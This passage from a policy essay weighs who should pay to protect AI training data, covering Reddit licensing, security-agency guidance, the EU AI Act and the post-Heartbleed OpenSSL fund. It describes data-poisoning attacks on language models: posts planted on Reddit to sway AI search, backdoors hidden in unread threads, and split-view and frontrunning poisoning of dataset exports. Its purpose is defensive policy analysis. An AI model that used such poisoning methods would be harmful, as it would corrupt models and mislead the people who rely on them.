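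The curator's own share of the harm, *s* in the decision inequality, is therefore larger for live pages. Planted posts annoy the people who read and moderate Reddit, whether or not an AI system ever repeats them. If a chatbot repeats one, it may name Reddit as the source. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that embarrassing answers also hurt AI companies and that solving the problem is more their responsibility than Reddit's. The article also mentions a German ruling that Google can be liable for what its AI summaries contain.

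Deleting unwanted posts quickly protects training data, as it does with vandalism on Wikipedia. But an attacker could plant a backdoor in old threads that nobody reads and no search returns, and moderators looking for advertisements have no reason to check those threads.

### Whether licence income rewards clean data

There is a reasonable case for Reddit to screen its posts better. Its customers train on the posts and also show them to users in answers, where a fake recommendation can embarrass the customer. Their contracts are nearing their end, so even a small effect on renewals would matter. If better screening raised the chance of keeping $140 million a year in licence income by five percentage points, it would be worth $7 million a year to Reddit, or 35 times the cost of the hypothetical $200,000 fix.

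Reddit can also find fake accounts more easily than its customers can, because it can compare when accounts joined, how they vote and whether they connect from the same place. A buyer who receives only the text has to judge by that alone, which the Cornell Tech experiments suggest is difficult. Both sides could gain if Reddit did the screening and charged for it.

The companies' public actions fit a different explanation, that they are selling exclusivity. Particle News reports that Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three others over alleged scraping. On 29 October 2026, Huffman announced a plan to require people to sign in to read most content. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026), the purpose is to deter scrapers. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, adds two other purposes, protecting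 user engagement and improving ad targeting.

Reddit was prepared to take a big risk for this. Huffman warned on the same day that the daily audience of about 130 million could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if search traffic kept falling, and the shares dropped 18% in after-hours trading. Yet requiring readers to sign in would hardly inconvenience a marketer who already has accounts for posting. It would also block developers without a licence from everything on Reddit, not just the planted comments.

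Social Media Today describes a dilemma for Reddit, which could open its data to every AI project and gain visibility in their answers, or strictly enforce its restrictions and make access more valuable. Choosing restrictions first makes commercial sense even for a company that cares about quality, because developers have little reason to pay Reddit to clean posts they can scrape for free. Quality might become a selling point once Reddit controls access.

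Advertising probably gives Reddit a stronger reason to remove fake accounts than licensing does. In 2025, a 1% gain in advertising revenue was worth about $20.6 million, compared with $1.4 million for a 1% gain in other revenue. Advertisers want to reach people, not bots, and a company that can plant free praise in a discussion has less need to buy an advertisement next to it. But Reddit has less incentive to remove a planted post that starts a lively discussion, because the discussion keeps people on the site, where they see more advertisements.

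The public evidence suggests that Reddit and Stack Exchange act more to keep their archives exclusive than to meet a demand for clean data. Both restricted copying because the archives are commercially valuable, and Stack Exchange openly gave that reason. Reddit's work against manipulation predates its licences and has other justifications. As at Wikimedia, *P* could still be zero despite the income from AI companies, since buyers may pay for access and screen the text themselves.

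## Official guidance, law and shared funding

A company that licenses Reddit's posts can ask for better screening in its contract, but a developer that downloads a free data export has no contract. Governments could require curators to prevent poisoning, or pay them to do it. So far, security agencies have only recommended fixes, and the European Union's AI Act mainly regulates companies that build AI systems and largely exempts people who give data away. Neither provides money for curators. Shared funding has a precedent in software. In 2014, technology companies set up a fund to support OpenSSL, a free encryption program, after a flaw in it had exposed a large part of the web.

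### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which gives advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. Its account of split-view and frontrunning poisoning comes from Carlini and colleagues, as do the main fixes. The table shows what the agencies ask of each side.

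| Type of data | Asked of curators | Asked of data users |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of links, such as LAION-2B | Publish a checksum for each item, download the items again periodically, and remove or flag any that have changed | Compare checksums on download and discard every mismatch |
| Exports, such as Wikipedia's | Copy pages in random order, and allow time to review edits before release | Use only exports that a trusted party has verified |
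| Web crawls | No specific fix | Rely on material that appears on many different sites |

Some of this would take a lot of computing and human review. Downloading LAION-5B took ten machines one week, so checking it every three months would take about 40 machine-weeks a year, and someone would still have to decide which of the changed images were harmful. The strict rule of discarding every mismatch would have removed 62% of the CC3M images still online.

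The agencies also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Nobody can inspect five billion pictures, and Wikipedia always contains mistakes. Curators who give their data away have little reason to sign a statement that others could later use against them.

For exports, the agencies recommend "freezing edits to content" until reviewers have seen them. Taken literally, that would stop volunteers from removing vandalism as well as vandals from adding it. Carlini and colleagues proposed holding back the exported copy while editing continued on the live site. Exporting pages in random order may also be pointless for Wikimedia's new files if every page in them shares one cut-off time.

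For crawls, one of the agencies' suggestions is to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make a single planted comment useless, but propagandists already publish the same text in many places. The rule would also exclude legitimate pages that appear in only one place.

The agencies put the responsibility on "those who train and fine-tune AI models". They advise organisations that cannot check a web crawl not to use one until better safeguards exist. A large company can hire people to check the crawl, but a university group would have to give up nearly all the documents in corpora such as Dolma 3.

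None of this is compulsory. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA only encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice. The main audience is organisations that use AI, not curators such as Wikimedia and LAION.

The advice could still affect curators through purchasing. The agencies tell data users to "strongly consider" demanding a formal certificate from dataset and model providers. If government departments refused to buy models without one, developers could lose sales and might pay curators for the evidence they needed. That would make *P* greater than zero in the decision inequality.

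### Whom the EU AI Act binds

The AI Act is binding, but its rules on training data apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applications. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires companies that build these systems to manage where their data comes from and how they clean it. The datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 10 deals with bias at length but does not mention poisoning.

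The European Commission's *Article 15* covers poisoning under cybersecurity. It requires the same companies to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, but it does not specify checksums, waiting periods or any other method.

These companies have until 2 December 2027 to comply with Article 15 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The original timetable had all of the Act's rules in force by 2 August 2027. Legislators changed the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

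The EU AI Act could apply to a data publisher as a supplier. Under *Article 25*, anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's builder on the information and help the builder needs to comply. This does not apply to those who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. *Recital 103*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, counts data among free and open-source components.

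Wikipedia's export therefore appears to be exempt, since anyone may copy and reuse the text under an open licence. Common Crawl's position is less certain. It charges nothing, but it copies pages that belong to other people and cannot put them under an open licence itself.

The exemption does not cover components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", including through paid support or related services. Reddit's licensed archive would not qualify, and Wikimedia Enterprise's paid feeds might not either, even though the same text is free elsewhere. This could complicate efforts to pay for security. If a developer paid a curator directly for a cleaner export, a regulator might treat the export as a commercial product, and the curator could take on legal duties by accepting the money. A grant for general security work would be less likely to count as a price, but the recital does not settle the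 question.

Even a supplier without the exemption may be too far from the final product for Article 25 to apply. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the duty should bind only suppliers that contract directly with the builder about the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needed from its own suppliers. On that reading, a company that built hiring software on an OpenAI model would ask OpenAI about the training data, and OpenAI would have to ask Reddit under their own contract. For a free download, usually nobody would have a contractual duty to answer.

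The main reason for this reading is that a builder may not know who all the earlier suppliers are, and a supplier may not know that its product has ended up in a high-risk system. Schnurr also worries that a broader duty would extend high-risk rules to ordinary digital services. But the reading is a recommendation that no court has to follow. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow duty. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, does guarantee its authors' independence.

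Most of these models are general-purpose models, which have separate rules. According to the security company SOCRadar, Article 53 requires their developers to document how they acquired, selected and curated their training data. A developer could satisfy a requirement like this by truthfully recording that it had downloaded the latest Wikipedia export and removed the formatting. The record would help an investigator after an attack, but would not keep poisoned text out of the training data. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* adds that developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

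The Act relies on encouragement for free data. Under the European Commission's *Recital 89*, people who publish open-source components should be encouraged to provide documentation such as data sheets. These could be useful and would take very little work. Wikimedia could state in a data sheet whether all the pages in an export share a cut-off time, and LAION could state which kind of checksum it used and when it computed it. Developers need these facts to protect themselves, and they currently have to work them out from scattered or conflicting documents.

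### Who should pay for one safer export

If neither the agencies nor the law makes a curator act, someone has to decide whether a fix is worth buying and who should buy it. The first part is a matter of arithmetic. Let F be the yearly cost of a fix at the source, n the number of developers who use the export, and f what each would otherwise spend on filtering it. Let r be the share of that spending that the fix would make unnecessary. Fixing the export costs less than leaving everyone to filter alone when

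F < n × f × r

Suppose a waiting period costs Wikimedia $200,000 a year and each developer spends $50,000 a year looking for the same vandalism. If the waiting period replaced all of that work, it would save money overall with more than four developers, and with ten it would save $300,000 a year. But developers also have to screen copies of Wikipedia that reach them through Common Crawl, and the same software may do both jobs. If the waiting period removed only a fifth of each developer's filtering costs, it would take more than 20 developers to save money overall. These figures are invented, and the real share of costs removed, r, is unknown, but it affects the savings as much as the number of developers does.

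The calculation leaves out people who would never filter, who may include small research groups and people reading Wikipedia offline. A fix at the source is probably the only protection they will get.

One possible rule is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay. For short-lived vandalism, that is probably Wikimedia, which already processes its edit history every day. For comments on other people's websites, it is probably the model developer, who can delete them from its own copy of Common Crawl's archive without removing them for other users.

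However, the party best placed to do the work need not be the one that pays for it. Anderson's banks could not easily avoid liability for cash-machine fraud by withdrawing the machines, because customers wanted them. A curator that faced a large bill for data it gives away could stop publishing it. If Wikimedia did so, developers would crawl its site instead, at greater cost to Wikimedia and without any waiting period.

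The second candidate is whoever profits. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties among AI companies by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Its categories run from the makers of general-purpose models to the organisations that use them, and do not include data curators. If the principles were applied to curators as well, control and foreseeability would place responsibility on Wikimedia, which controls the export and has been able to foresee the problem since the 2023 warning. The benefit principle would place it on developers, who benefit most. This supports having Wikimedia make the fix and developers fund it.

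The money would be hard to collect because any developer could refuse to pay and still use the safer export. Universities and small companies would also benefit but could not contribute much.

The third candidate is the public. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that governments should treat public datasets as part of the "national security attack surface". A poisoned model could harm people who never chose it, including patients and citizens who depend on government services, and they have no practical way to pool money to pay a curator.

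However, Hershkovitz overstates how much has already happened. The executive summary presents four cases as evidence that poisoning is no longer hypothetical. One, "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION", refers to work by Carlini and colleagues, who did not alter the live site or the public dataset. Another comes from a research study of a model for prescribing the drug warfarin. The other two, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and users' corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, were real, but neither depended on a lapsed domain or a predictable export. The summary also recommends that agencies require better controls, but does not propose that governments pay curators to provide them.

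With public funding, taxpayers would subsidise profitable companies, and Wikipedia's editors might object if a government paid for decisions about whose reverts to trust. Paying for a checksum list or a new export schedule would be less intrusive, because neither requires an official to judge what an article says.

Developers have the strongest obligation to pay for fixes that mainly protect their models, and they can pass the cost on to their customers. Contributing public money is easier to justify for small users who cannot pay.

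### The fund that followed Heartbleed

Technology companies have jointly paid to secure free software before, including OpenSSL, which encrypts connections between browsers and websites. In April 2014, the public learned that OpenSSL contained Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers obtain private keys and passwords remotely. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular websites that used encrypted connections.

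The project had no full-time developers and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its business affairs, told LinuxInsider that it had received less than $2,000 in donations the previous year, "which was typical". Marquess thought that the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily and took it for granted should be the ones contributing, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Who pays free crypto developers?*

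Within weeks, many of those companies committed money through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, created to find and fund neglected projects. By the end of May, the initiative had 17 corporate backers, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). eWeek (2015) puts their commitments at about $5.5 million over three years. Had all 17 given equally, each would have paid about $108,000 a year, so the companies did not need to spend much.

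OpenSSL got only part of this money, and the fund would not disclose how much, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. The fund paid for two full-time developers for three years, a security audit, and a team meeting, which was the first in 15 years according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. There, the members drafted policies on security and new releases. Other donations paid for two more developers.

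Walden compared the project before and after. By the end of 2016, monthly code changes had tripled, the code had become much less complex, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Large changes to the code began only in February 2015, after ten months of building a team and writing policies.

The study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity. Heartbleed also brought volunteers and outside scrutiny, and Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of the software. But part-time volunteers would have struggled to do this much work, and the new developers' salaries are the most obvious explanation for much of it.

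People reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Walden concludes that a low count may mean only that nobody is looking very hard. The same could be true of the lack of known attacks on datasets, since few people have searched for poisoned ones.

OpenSSL (2023) describes the fund as a short-term measure. The project has since tried sponsorship and paid contracts for particular features, but has not found a reliable income.

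### Where datasets differ from OpenSSL

The biggest difference is that Heartbleed was an undeniable emergency. The companies that joined the fund were protecting their own websites from a flaw that anyone could test for. No comparable event has occurred with training data. OpenSSL had been important and short of money for years before Heartbleed, so the precedent suggests that companies will pay together after a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will do so beforehand.

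Damage from a poisoned dataset is also harder to repair. Once OpenSSL's developers had fixed the flaw, websites could install the new version, and the 100 most popular sites did so within 48 hours. Correcting a Wikipedia export does not repair a model that has already learned from the old one. Paying for prevention is therefore worth more with datasets, but companies are less likely to see the need for it, because the harm may not appear until long after training.

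An audit of a dataset also goes out of date faster than an audit of software. OpenSSL's code changes only when its developers approve it, whereas anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and Common Crawl collects billions of new copies of pages each year. A fund could pay experts to examine one export, but their findings would not apply to the next.

Curators also differ in how much they need outside funding. Common Crawl and LAION are closer to OpenSSL's position. Wikimedia could already afford a modest fix, so a grant would help mainly by giving its engineers a reason to put the work ahead of other projects.

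### What a shared fund could buy

The hypothetical $200,000 fix would have taken about 11% of the OpenSSL fund's yearly budget, so a fund that size could support several curators. It could inexpensively pay for signed datasets, which the NSA and its partners recommend. The curator computes a checksum of the finished dataset and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the curator approved that exact file. The agencies also recommend recording every later change in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

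This would let developers confirm that volunteers had not altered an unofficial copy of Stack Exchange's archive. If the company replaced a checksum, as one uploader alleges it did, the log would show when. Like a checksum, a signature would not help against frontrunning. The agencies also want the person who makes each change to sign it. That would suit a small company dataset better than Wikipedia, which people can edit without logging in.

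A neutral fund might also suit a curator that, like Common Crawl, allows its donors no control. Common Crawl might accept such a fund's money to label the comments on web pages, which would leave the archive intact. The Linux Foundation similarly said that it held the OpenSSL money itself so that projects could accept companies' support and remain independent.

The length of the grant would matter. Three years of funding would easily cover checksums for an image dataset, because the curator computes them once. But a waiting period for Wikipedia's exports would need an engineer to maintain it for as long as Wikimedia publishes the exports, and a curator that expected the money to run out might reasonably decide not to add one.
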